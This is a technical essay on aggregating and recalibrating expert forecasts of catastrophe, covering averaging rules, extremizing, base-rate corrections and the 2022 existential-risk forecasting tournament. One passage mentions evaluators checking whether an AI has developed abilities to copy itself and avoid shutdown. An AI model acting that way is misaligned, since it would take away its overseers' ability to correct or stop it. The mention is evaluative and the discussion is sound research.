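Grilo excluded the zeros as unreasonable, but supposed that the forecasters who gave them meant an astronomically low risk. If they did, excluding the zeros biases the combined estimate upwards. Replacing the seven zeros for AI risk with the lowest nonzero answer would cut the geometric mean of odds from 0.0055% to 0.0023% a year, but would cut the arithmetic mean by only 4%.

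The effect is stronger on a small panel. If the expert who said 0.01% says zero instead and the analyst drops her answer, the geometric mean of odds rises from 0.66% to 1.9%, even though her estimate fell. Replacing her zero with 0.1%, as some studies do, gives 1.0%, and replacing it with one in a hundred million gives 0.11%. The best remedy is to ask her for a number above zero. If she can't be reached, the analyst can use the median, which stays the same as long as her answer is among the low ones.

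### The case for each rule

The mean is the right rule if one of the experts is right and the analyst has no idea which. Each of the five then has a one-in-five chance of being right, so the combined probability is the mean of their estimates, 5.2%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers two experts who say 1% and 10%, and someone who knows nothing about the subject or which expert to trust. The mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. With five experts, the mean is always at least a fifth of the highest estimate, so it always allows for the possibility that the most alarmed expert is right.

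The mean also keeps a panel's answers consistent when the questions divide a risk by cause. Suppose one expert gives 10% to an AI catastrophe and 0.1% to a pandemic, another gives the reverse, and the two events can't both happen. Each expert's total risk is then 10.1%. The means are 5.05% for each cause, which also add up to 10.1%, but the geometric means of odds are about 1.04% each, which add up to only 2.1%.

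The median protects against careless answers, typing errors and people who exaggerate to influence the result, but it can jump when the panel is divided. If sixteen of thirty experts say 0.1% and fourteen say 20%, the median is 0.1%, but it becomes 20% if two of the sixteen switch to the higher estimate.

The geometric mean of odds suits experts with independent evidence, because independent evidence multiplies odds. If a new finding triples every expert's odds, it also triples the geometric mean, so the analyst gets the same result by combining the estimates before or after the update. With the arithmetic mean of their probabilities, the order matters. Tripling all five experts' odds and then averaging gives 12%, while averaging first and then tripling the odds gives 14%.

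The choice of rule is also related to the choice of score. Suppose two experts give estimates of 10% and 50%. Compared with picking one of the two at random, using their mean, 30%, improves the expected Brier score by 0.04 whether or not the event happens, and no other forecast guarantees as large an improvement. For the log score, the forecast that guarantees the largest improvement is the geometric mean of odds, 25%. An analyst who prefers the log score because it separates small probabilities therefore has some reason to prefer the geometric mean of odds.

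On 847 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the geometric mean of odds had a log score of 0.370, the median 0.380 and the mean 0.392 (lower is better). This is modest evidence for the geometric mean, but it comes from ordinary questions with dozens of forecasters each, so it can't show whether the alarmed minority on a catastrophe panel is right.

### Averages of calibrated forecasts

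Ranjan and Gneiting proved in 2010 that a weighted average of experts' forecasts is generally uncalibrated, even if every expert is calibrated. The exceptions are trivial, such as experts who always agree.

*Algorithmic Expert Aggregation* (Tang and Zhang, 2026) gives an example that shows why. The world is in one of three equally likely states, in which an event has a probability of 10%, 50% and 70% respectively. The first expert can't tell the first two states apart and says 30% in both. The second can't tell the last two apart and says 60% in both.

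| State | First expert | Second expert | Average | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| 2 | 30% | 60% | 45% | 50% |
| 3 | 70% | 60% | 65% | 70% |

Both experts are calibrated. When the first says 30%, for example, the event's probability is 10% half the time and 50% the other half, so the event happens 30% of the time. But the average of the two experts' estimates is not calibrated, because when it is 20%, the event happens only 10% of the time. Changing the weights doesn't help, because a weighted average is right in the first state only if the second expert gets all the weight, and in the third state only if the first expert does.

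The average goes wrong because each expert knows something the other doesn't. In the first state, the second expert recognizes the state exactly, and averaging pulls that expert's estimate toward the first expert's vaguer one. Tang and Zhang show how to construct a calibrated combination, but their method requires the analyst to know how likely each state is and what each expert would say in it. Nobody knows this for a catastrophe panel, so in practice analysts adjust the average with a simple formula.

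### Extremizing

Extremizing means moving the combined forecast away from 50%, usually by raising its odds to a power greater than 1. This is Platt scaling with a slope above 1 and no intercept. In the five-expert example, raising the odds of the geometric mean to the power 1.5 lowers the forecast from 0.66% to about 0.05%.

Baron, Mellers and colleagues justify this in two ways in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014). One is that errors near 0 and 1 can be much larger in one direction than the other. If the right answer is 0.1%, an expert can be too high by many percentage points but too low by at most 0.1, so the errors don't cancel in the mean. If the experts' log odds scatter evenly around the right value with a standard deviation of 1.5, as in the first section, the mean of their probabilities will be about 0.3%, three times too high. The median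 and the geometric mean of odds don't have this problem.

The other justification, which applies to all three rules, is that experts have different evidence. An expert who knows she has seen only part of it sensibly gives a moderate estimate. When many experts with different evidence all lean the same way, someone who had all their evidence could be more confident than any of them. If each expert's caution multiplies her log odds by a factor c below 1, an exponent of 1/c undoes it.

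The right exponent depends on how much the experts' evidence overlaps. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, illustrate this with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed one. Someone draws a coin at random, and two forecasters each see it land heads. Each should give a probability of 2/3, or odds of 2 to 1, that it is the two-headed coin. If they saw the same flip, the combined probability should also be 2/3. If they saw separate flips, it should be 4/5, or odds of 4 to 1, which corresponds to an exponent of 2.

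If thirty forecasters each saw a separate flip, the exponent would be 30. Their stated probabilities would be the same in either case, so the analyst can't infer the exponent from them. A panel that has discussed its evidence has less private information left, so it needs less extremizing.

Baron and colleagues estimated exponents from the first year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament with 1,973 forecasters. They used 80 questions with two possible outcomes and split the forecasters on each question by how they rated their own expertise.

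| Forecasters | Rule | Best exponent | Brier score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| More expert | Mean | 2.43 | 0.187 → 0.148 |
| More expert | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 → 0.160 |
| Less expert | Mean | 3.08 | 0.196 → 0.139 |
| Less expert | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 → 0.153 |

The pattern fits both justifications. The median needed a smaller exponent than the mean, as expected if one-sided errors distort only the mean. The more expert group also needed less extremizing, presumably because its members thought they were missing less information.

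The exponents are less certain than their reported errors suggest. Baron and colleagues give errors of 0.03 to 0.09, but these are standard deviations across fits that each leave out one question. Because these fits share nearly all their data, the standard formula for the standard error multiplies the standard deviation by about nine, roughly the square root of the number of questions. The exponent of 2.43 then has a standard error of about 0.45.

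Applying the exponent of 2.43 to a catastrophe would reduce the five experts' mean from 5.2% to 0.09%, and applying 1.78 would reduce their median from 1% to 0.03%. Baron and colleagues chose the exponents to minimize the Brier score, which differs little between small probabilities, so their fit provides little evidence about how to adjust forecasts in this range.

On the Metaculus questions, extremizing the geometric mean by raising its odds to the power 2.5 slightly improved its Brier score, from 0.116 to 0.115, but worsened its log score, from 0.370 to 0.386. The need for extremizing can also change over time. Metaculus forecasts were clearly too moderate before 2020 and much better calibrated afterward.

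Some forecasters' estimates need to be made less extreme. Baron and colleagues later found cases in which the best exponent was below 1, presumably because the original forecasts were much too extreme. The median slope that Han and Budescu fitted to economists' forecasts was 0.73 for unemployment and 1.05 for economic growth.

### Away from what?

Ordinary extremizing assumes that an expert with no evidence would say 50%. This is reasonable for a question such as who will win a two-candidate election, but an expert who knows nothing specific about a rare event would start from a low base rate.

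Suppose a basket holds 999 fair coins and one two-headed coin. After seeing a coin drawn from it land heads once, a forecaster should put the chance that it is the two-headed coin at 0.2%. If two forecasters each saw a separate flip of that coin land heads, their combined estimate should be 0.4%, because both flips are evidence for the two-headed coin. Squaring the odds, which is correct when the starting probability is 50%, would give 0.0004% here. That is a thousand times too low, and it lowers the estimate when the second flip should raise it.

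In Tang and Zhang's example, the average of 45% should likewise rise to 50%, but ordinary extremizing, which moves averages away from 50%, would lower it. Moving each average away from the event's overall probability of 43% shifts it in the right direction in all three states.

A more general formula moves the forecast away from any starting point. If L is the combined forecast in log odds and L₀ is the starting point, the corrected log odds are

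L + γ(L − L₀)

When the starting point is 50%, L₀ is zero and the formula is the same as raising the odds to the power 1 + γ. The table shows the formula applied to the five experts' geometric mean of 0.66%, with γ = 0.5.

| Starting point | 0.66% becomes |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 0.16% |
| 2% | 0.38% |
| 0.1% | 1.7% |

The starting point therefore changes the answer by a factor of about thirty and determines whether extremizing lowers or raises the estimated probability of a catastrophe.

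In *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs*, Peker and Wilkening (2025) estimate the forecasters' shared prior, the probability they would give without private evidence, by also asking each forecaster to predict the average of the others' forecasts. A forecaster knows that the others may not have seen her private evidence, so she expects their average to be lower than her own forecast if her evidence points to a high risk, and higher if it is reassuring. With no private evidence, she expects their average to match her own forecast, so the shared prior is the probability at which the two answers coincide.

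To find it, the analyst fits a straight line to the answers:

prediction of the others' average = β₀ + β₁ × own forecast

The estimated prior is β₀/(1 − β₁). If β₀ is 0.04% and β₁ is 0.6, the estimated prior is 0.1%. With these values, an expert who says 1% expects the others to average 0.64%, and one who says 0.01% expects them to average 0.046%.

Peker and Wilkening tested this on 908 tasks about science statements, US state capitals, American football and the prices of artworks, with 79 to 99 forecasters per task. The average forecast was on the wrong side of 50% in 284 of them. Many people think, for example, that a state's largest city is its capital, and ordinary extremizing, which moves the average away from 50%, makes their shared mistake worse. Moving the average away from the estimated prior gave a better Brier score than ordinary extremizing, by 0.056 with γ = 1.5 and 0.066 with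 γ = 2. The gains came from the science and state capital tasks, and the two methods performed about equally well on the football and artwork tasks.

When the average forecast was above 50%, the method correctly lowered 223 of 263 forecasts for false statements, but it also wrongly lowered 146 of 415 forecasts for true ones.

For a catastrophe panel, the estimated prior would be sensitive to small errors in β₀. If β₀ in the example above came out 0.3 percentage points too high, the estimated prior would be 0.85% instead of 0.1%, and the correction would lower the panel's 0.66% instead of raising it. If β₀ came out slightly negative, the estimated prior would be negative too. Most answers about a catastrophe are clustered near zero, and Peker and Wilkening warn that the fit can fail when forecasts are clustered or forecasters are few. They had to exclude two further tasks because the estimated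 prior was not between 0 and 1.

Like reciprocal scoring, the method can't reveal an error that all the experts share, such as a wrong starting figure taken from the same well-known book.

### Recalibrating before or after combining

An analyst can recalibrate each expert's answer and then combine the results, or combine the answers first and recalibrate once. Turner and colleagues compared these options in 2014, using 176 resolved geopolitical questions and 1,401 volunteer forecasters. They used the two-parameter map in every version and scored each version on questions they had not used to fit it.

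| Method | Brier score | Improvement on the plain average |
|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities, then recalibrate | 0.120 | 21.9% |
| Recalibrate, then average the probabilities | 0.123 | 19.7% |
| Recalibrate, then average in log odds | 0.112 | 26.7% |
| Recalibrate with individual maps, then average the probabilities | 0.141 | 8% |
| Recalibrate with individual maps, then average in log odds | 0.110 | 28.2% |

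When they averaged probabilities, averaging before recalibrating was slightly better than recalibrating first. Ranjan and Gneiting's theorem suggests this result, since the average of even perfectly recalibrated forecasts is uncalibrated and can only be corrected afterward. But the difference is small, and the 95% interval for the first method's improvement was wide, from 8.8% to 35.4%.

If all the experts share one map, averaging their log odds before recalibrating gives the same result as averaging them afterward. This is because the map is a straight line in log odds, so the average of a + b·Lᵢ over the experts is a + b times the average of the Lᵢ. The third method is therefore the same as taking the geometric mean of odds and applying Platt scaling to it. Its advantage over the first method comes from averaging in log odds rather than from recalibrating first. Turner and colleagues didn't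 report an uncorrected average of log odds, so we can't tell from their results how much of the 26.7% came from averaging in log odds and how much from the map.

Individual maps had the best average score, but the single shared map did better on 131 of the 176 questions, so the advantage of individual maps came from large gains on a few questions. Turner and colleagues concluded that individual maps weren't worth the extra complexity.

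The shared map in the third method had a slope of 1.16 and an intercept that roughly halved the odds. It would turn the five experts' 0.66% into 0.15%. The slope is much closer to 1 than Baron and colleagues' exponents, partly because averaging in log odds already avoids the effect of one-sided errors. The intercept may also explain some of the difference, because when most events don't happen and forecasters overestimate their probabilities, a map without an intercept can lower the forecasts only with a steeper slope.

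### With thirty experts and forty questions

Turner and colleagues had more than four times as many outcomes as a typical catastrophe panel. With forty questions, their interval for the improvement would be about twice as wide, at 28 percentage points either way, which exceeds any difference between the methods in the table. Choosing the rule in advance, from the arguments above, is therefore better than keeping whichever scores best.

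The median and the geometric mean of odds are almost equally precise for a panel of thirty. With the private errors of 1.5 and shared error of 1 used earlier, the total error in log odds has a standard deviation of 1.04 for the geometric mean and about 1.06 for the median. The median also works even when some experts answer zero, so it is a good default for a panel with no sharp division. Extreme answers affect the geometric mean less than in the five-expert example. If one of thirty experts changes her answer from 0.1% to one in a hundred million, the combined odds fall by about a third.

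The mean is harder to recalibrate because its bias depends on how much the experts disagree. Suppose their log odds have a standard deviation of 0.7 on the seed questions and 1.5 on the catastrophe. For small probabilities, one-sided errors then make the mean about 1.3 times too high on the seed questions and three times too high on the catastrophe. A map fitted to the seed questions would correct only for the smaller bias, so the mean for the catastrophe would still be too high. The mean is still worth reporting next to the median, since it shows the client how much of the estimated risk comes from a few alarmed experts.

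Thirty experts with forty outcomes should normally share one map, since individual maps did worse on most questions even when there were 176.

Extremizing should not be a separate step after Platt scaling, because the fitted slope already includes it. If there are too few outcomes to estimate the slope, the analyst can fix it at 1, which means no extremizing. If the experts clearly have different evidence, the analyst can instead use a prior centred slightly above 1.

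A map with any slope other than 1 also has a starting point, the forecast it leaves unchanged. Suppose a quarter of the seed events happen, and the fitted map has a slope of 1.5 and leaves 25% unchanged. It would lower the panel's estimate from 0.66% to 0.09%. But if the experts' starting point for the catastrophe was 0.1%, the same slope should have raised their estimate to 1.7%.

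## Whether calibration carries over from resolved questions to catastrophes

The case for recalibrating a panel's probability of catastrophe has three premises:

1. The outcomes of the seed questions are enough to estimate the panel's error on those questions.
2. The panel makes the same error about the catastrophe.
3. The map still holds at the probability of the catastrophe, which is usually lower than any forecast in the calibration set.

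The seed questions can test only the first premise, but the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides some evidence about the other two.

### The 2022 tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics or existential risk in general. They forecast alone at first, then discussed the questions in teams and could revise their answers. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

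| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% (AI experts) |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% (AI experts) |

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the groups disagreed most about AI, in percentage points, and least about nuclear war. Participants who gave a high probability to one risk also tended to give high probabilities to the others.

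The specialists were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long been concerned about existential risk. Part of the gap between the two groups' estimates may therefore reflect who agreed to take part.

### The check on short-range accuracy

The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and specialists answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat an algorithm that extended the current trend.

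The correlations between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This doesn't rule out a moderate relationship. With 169 participants, a correlation has to exceed about 0.15 to be statistically significant, and scores based on 38 questions depend a lot on luck. If only 30% of the variation in those scores reflected lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.27 between skill and risk estimates would appear as 0.15. But the tournament provides no reason to prefer either the high or the low estimates of catastrophe.

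### More than one error to correct

Forty independent questions are enough to measure, to within a factor of 2.4 in the odds, how much a panel generally over- or underestimates. That would allow a rough correction if the panel made the same error on every subject, but the tournament's participants underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among specialists. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million.

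A calibration map fitted to both subjects together could have little overall error and still be wrong about each. An analyst interested in AI risk might therefore use only the AI questions, but this leaves very few outcomes. Superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results AI systems achieved on four benchmarks, and specialists gave 24.6%.

Since all four outcomes happened, the maximum likelihood estimate of the intercept would be infinite. With a prior standard deviation of 1 on the intercept, the intercept-only map multiplies the superforecasters' odds by about 9 if the four outcomes are treated as independent, which would raise their 2.13% probability of an AI catastrophe to 17%. If the outcomes are treated as a single surprise, the map multiplies the odds by 2.3, which would raise the probability to 4.7%.

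Neither result is credible as it stands, because the four questions were about how fast AI would improve. They give no direct evidence of how well the superforecasters judge what a very capable AI would do or how governments would respond to it.

### Two groups with similar records

Similar records lead to similar recalibration maps, so the analyst would apply roughly the same correction to the superforecasters' 2.13% and the AI experts' 12%. The experts' odds are 6.3 times as high. An intercept multiplies both groups' odds by the same number, so the ratio stays at 6.3. A slope of 0.5 would reduce the ratio to 2.5. The two groups' odds would become equal only with a slope of zero, which ignores the forecasts.

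Whatever the right probability is, at least one group's odds must be wrong by a factor of 2.5 or more (the square root of 6.3). That group's error about the catastrophe therefore differs from the error in its record. Two groups with different evidence can both be calibrated and still give different probabilities, but these groups had months to share their evidence, and the gap hardly narrowed.

The disagreement can be much wider. In a 2023 follow-up project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. After eight weeks, the median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% among the sceptics. By the same reasoning, at least one group's odds are wrong by a factor of 14 or more.

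Errors about a catastrophe might plausibly not appear in short-range forecasts. Karger and colleagues report that the strongest proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. They suggest that participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views as the risk of embarrassing feedback fell. If so, short-range questions would not reveal the most important part of this group's error.

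A similar problem could affect the sceptics. Several of them started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. An algorithm that predicted no change performed well on the tournament's short-range questions, but it would never predict a catastrophe. A forecaster could therefore earn a good record over three years by relying on an assumption that holds only while nothing extraordinary happens.

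A forecast of catastrophe may also change the outcome. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that forecasts influence investment and regulation, which affect AI development. If a 10% forecast leads governments to take precautions that cut the risk from 10% to 2%, the forecast was right for a world without those precautions but too high for the actual one. A forecast of a benchmark score is much less likely to prompt anyone to prevent that score.

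### The base rate in the intercept

Extending a fitted line below the data is unstable, as the twelve-question example showed. Even if the slope were known perfectly, the intercept would still be a problem because it depends on how often the seed events happened.

In that example, five of the twelve events happened, and the intercept-only map multiplied the panel's odds by 2.3. Suppose the analyst had taken the twelve questions from a longer list. For each of the seven that resolved "no", the list had two more questions with the same forecast that also resolved "no". On the full list, five of 26 events happened, and the map would multiply the odds by 0.8. The panel's judgment is the same in both cases, but leaving out uneventful questions makes it look as if the panel underestimates risk.

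The same problem arises when the analyst moves from the seed questions to a class of much rarer events. Let π be the share of events that happen in each class. If the panel would give the same spread of forecasts to events in both classes, and the same spread to non-events, Bayes' rule implies that only the intercept changes:

a(target) = a(seed) + logit(π(target)) − logit(π(seed))

Suppose 30% of the seed events happen but only 1% of events like the target do. The odds are 0.43 for the seeds and 0.0101 for the target class, so the analyst also has to divide the corrected odds by about 42. If the fitted map gave a 2% probability of catastrophe, this adjustment would lower it to about 0.05%.

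But the 1% is only an assumption, and an analyst who knew how often such catastrophes happen would have much less need for a panel. If the rate were 0.1%, the divisor would be 428 and the answer 0.005%, so a tenfold error in the assumed rate produces a tenfold error in the result.

The experts may also have allowed for the catastrophe's rarity already. Suppose an expert starts from a base rate of 1%, finds evidence that doubles the odds, and correctly estimates 2%. Dividing her odds by 42 would count the rarity twice. The full division is right only for an expert who starts from a base rate of 30%.

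The table shows how both assumptions affect a map's 2%. "Half" means that the experts have made half the necessary adjustment in log odds.

| Share of target-like events that happen | Experts have fully allowed for rarity | Half | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 0.7% | 0.25% |
| 1% | 2% | 0.3% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.1% | 0.005% |

An analyst needs seed questions from at least two classes to measure how far experts allow for rarity. The analyst could ask twenty questions from a class in which half the events usually happen and twenty from one in which 5% do. If the experts fully allow for the difference, one intercept fits both classes. If they make no allowance, the intercepts should differ by a factor of 19 in the odds. The test would be rough, because there is a 36% chance that none of the twenty rarer events happens.

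### The sceptics' case

Some critics conclude that such probabilities should not influence policy at all. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past frequencies, a theory or personal judgment, and that none of these can justify a probability of human extinction caused by AI.

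Estimating a probability from past frequencies requires a reference class. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these is informative about whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Each class would give a different π for the base-rate correction, and the analyst therefore has no good reason to choose one.

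Theory can replace frequencies when the system is purely physical. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use impact energy to calculate how large an asteroid would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. No comparable theory connects small AI accidents to extinction.

People might trust a forecaster's judgment about catastrophes if the forecaster has a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a record is almost no evidence of how well someone estimates small probabilities. They imagine one forecaster who knows and reports the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never gives a forecast below 1%. They calculate that, if the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, telling the two apart would take about a hundred million forecasts from each with the log score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

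These figures assume that the two forecasters answer different questions, so chance differences between the questions obscure the difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough with either score, or about 1,000 if every event had a true probability below 1%. Overestimation of small risks is therefore detectable in principle, but forty outcomes are too few.

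Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the log score's heavy penalty for near-zero forecasts leads someone unsure about a risk to report the high end of her range. This argument is weaker. Suppose she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%. Her best report under the log score is the average, about 0.5%, and if her uncertainty is justified, such events also happen about 0.5% of the time.

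*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends supplementing probabilities with other measures. Lohn imagines a die with a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides nobody has seen. Someone who goes by the three visible sides might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. But only one of the six sides is known to have a star, so what Lohn calls the Belief is 1/6. As many as four sides could have stars, so the Plausibility is 4/6. The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures ignorance.

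Experts could report three numbers that add up to 1: their certainty that the catastrophe will happen, their certainty that it won't, and their ignorance. Lohn shows that a probability of 25% could stand for 0.25, 0.75 and 0, or for 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. In the first case, the expert has strong evidence against a catastrophe, while in the second she knows almost nothing. A single probability doesn't show that difference, which matters to someone deciding whether to pay for more research.

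Sarma and colleagues, writing for the research organization RAND, also warn that forecasters who are calibrated on short, precise questions, such as whether an AI will score above 90% on a certain test, may be badly calibrated on when AI will match human intelligence. They advise planners to use forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, rather than to optimize around a single number.

### Replies to the sceptics

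A decision-maker who refuses to state a probability still acts as if the probability were within some range. Suppose a $10 million safeguard would halve the chance of a disaster that costs $10 billion. The safeguard is worth buying, on average, if the chance of the disaster is above 0.2%. A government that weighs only these costs and rejects the safeguard is acting as if the chance were below 0.2%.

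Hickman (2024) makes a similar point in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and that good policies are compatible with a range of risk estimates. Hickman, who then worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, asks how much the risk would increase and what the range is. Both claims rely on rough probabilities that Narayanan and Kapoor don't state.

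Lohn's measures don't remove the need for a probability either. In the case of near-total ignorance, Belief is 0.1% and Plausibility is 99.7%. The safeguard's threshold of 0.2% falls between them, so the measures don't settle the decision. They would also be hard to calibrate, because if an expert gave that range on every seed question, almost any set of outcomes would be consistent with her answers.

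But the need for a probability doesn't make a recalibrated one accurate. The sceptics are right that a record on resolved questions cannot show that a forecast of catastrophe is reliable. Their argument applies more strongly to policies that restrict people's freedom, which a government has to justify to the people affected, than to cheap precautions that make sense across most of the range of estimates.

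There is more agreement on intermediate events. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that past skill at forecasting AI milestones is evidence of future skill at the same task, and they would welcome forecasts of economic effects. Hickman argues that much of the value of forecasting existential risk comes from identifying the events that would precede a catastrophe and recording who is consistently wrong about them.

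### Rare seed questions in the same field

Seed questions about rare events in the target's field would make transfer more plausible. For a panel on pandemics, the analyst could ask, for each of 100 countries and each of five years, how likely it is that a laboratory accident will infect a member of the public. If the panel is calibrated and its answers are all near 1%, about five of the 500 events should happen. If five do happen and the outcomes are independent, the 95% interval for the true frequency runs from 0.3% to 2.3%. This would show whether the 1% forecasts are wrong by more than about a factor of three, which forty mixed questions cannot do.

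Harford notes that smaller losses of money or life can be observed and may be informative about larger risks. The difficulty is that the larger risks can be many times the size of the smaller ones. In the LEAP survey described earlier, the death toll that counts as a catastrophe is about 16 million times the 50 deaths that count as a smaller AI disaster. If the frequency of disasters is inversely proportional to the number of deaths, catastrophes are about 16 million times rarer than disasters with at least 50 deaths. If it is inversely proportional to the square root of that number, they are only about 4,000 times rarer. A short record of small disasters would fit either rule reasonably well.

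A seed question can help choose between two groups only if they answer it differently. The smaller AI disaster would be little help, because the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median superforecaster gave it a 70% chance, close to the experts' 62%.

A better example from the 2022 tournament is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists gave it 9%. If it happens, the evidence will favour the specialists by nine to one, but if it doesn't, the evidence will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to one.

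### Chains of precursor events

Another approach is to divide the path to catastrophe into steps and score forecasts of the early ones. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters for *Conditional Trees* (2024) to find events whose outcomes would change their estimates of AI risk. The interviews produced 75 forecasting questions, which the experts arranged in simplified networks of conditional probabilities.

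Splitting an estimate into a chain of conditional probabilities shows which part a known error affects. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that superforecasters surveyed after the 2022 tournament gave a 13% chance that AI would fully substitute for human labour, or have comparable effects, by 2070. They put extinction by 2100 at 1% if that happened, and AI-caused extinction at 0.225% overall. These figures imply a risk of about 0.11% if AI didn't reach that level by 2070.

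If the surprises on the four AI benchmarks justify multiplying the odds of such an AI by 9, its probability rises from 13% to 57%, and the overall risk of extinction rises from 0.225% to about 0.6%. Applying the same correction directly to the 0.225% would give 2%. The first calculation corrects only the step for which there is evidence of an error, but it is approximate, since medians don't necessarily combine this way and the questions were worded slightly differently.

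Chains can also expose inconsistent answers before any of the questions resolve. Hickman imagines someone who puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to a very disruptive AI-enabled cyberattack, and would raise the first estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These numbers can't all be right, because the attack scenario alone contributes 1% of one in a thousand, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the stated total.

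The precursors found so far would settle only a small part of the disagreement. In the 2023 project, participants looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, which evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. They also did not resolve how much to trust a group's forecasts for 2100 if its forecasts for 2030 prove right.

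Scoring the earlier steps in a chain of forecasts doesn't test the last one. If the last step is a 4% chance that a dangerous AI causes a catastrophe, those scores can't show whether the figure should be 0.4% or 40%.

### Repeated panels

An analyst can test forecasts without knowing the final outcome by asking the same panel the same questions every year. A coherent forecaster's probability today equals the probability she expects, on average, to hold next year. If she expected to raise it, she should raise it now. Her revisions should therefore average zero over many unrelated questions, and a steady drift in one direction suggests that her earlier forecasts were biased.

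Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive have moved earlier. Sarma and colleagues report that, between two surveys a year apart, the median date by which AI researchers expected machines to outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. Forecasts from prediction markets and from models based on computing power also moved earlier. These shifts suggest that previous forecasts put the date too late, but they were all responses to the same few years of progress, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent shifts would be.

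Only a pattern across many questions would show that a panel tends to start too low. A rise on one question isn't a sign of bias, because forecasts of something that happens have to rise at some point. For example, Metaculus forecasters gave a 34% chance in mid-December 2021 that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. They raised it to 45% by late January and to 70% on 11 February, and the invasion began on 24 February.

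The test detects only errors that forecasters later correct in response to evidence. If a panel is wrong about the catastrophe and never changes its mind, its revisions will average zero, so the test will miss the error. In the 2023 project, the medians moved only from 0.10% to 0.12% for the sceptics and from 25% to 20% for the concerned group over eight weeks of work.

### Reporting a range

Publishing only one corrected probability hides the assumptions that determine it, so it is better to report a range over the plausible maps and base rates, along with the panel's uncorrected answer. The table gives both for the five experts whose median was 1%, using the twelve-question calibration set. Five of those twelve events happened, so if 1% of events like the target happen, the full base-rate correction divides the odds by 71.

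| Map | Experts have fully allowed for rarity | Half | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1% | 0.12% | 0.014% |
| Intercept only | 2.3% | 0.28% | 0.033% |

The choice of map changes the answer by a factor of 2.3, and the assumption about rarity changes it by a factor of about 70. Random error in the fitted map adds further uncertainty. With full allowance for rarity, the 95% interval for the intercept-only estimate runs from 0.5% to 9%. If the panel contains groups as far apart as those in the tournament, the report should give a separate range for each, because averaging them would hide their disagreement.

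The client can then compare the range with the probability at which the decision would change, which is 0.2% for the $10 million safeguard. Both estimates in the table are above that threshold if the experts have fully allowed for rarity, but below it if they have made no allowance. The analyst should therefore ask the experts what base rate they started from, and test them on seed questions from both common and rare classes.

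## Language models as additional estimators

A specialist panel can answer perhaps forty questions before its members lose patience, while a language model can answer thousands overnight. Models might therefore help with small samples in two ways. An analyst could add their forecasts to the panel's as extra independent estimates, or use them in place of the panel's and fit a recalibration map to thousands of resolved questions.

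Language models add some information to human forecasts on ordinary questions, but less than the number of models suggests. Calibrating a model on a large set of resolved questions corrects only that model's forecasts. If thirty experts have answered forty resolved questions, the calibration map for the experts' forecasts still depends on those forty outcomes.

### Language models as panelists

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) ran Delphi studies in which language models filled every role. They gave one model five "personas", such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and each persona produced an estimate with reasons. A model acting as mediator summarized the answers anonymously, and the personas then revised their estimates. The 3,715 model calls cost about $530. A human Delphi study typically takes three to four months.

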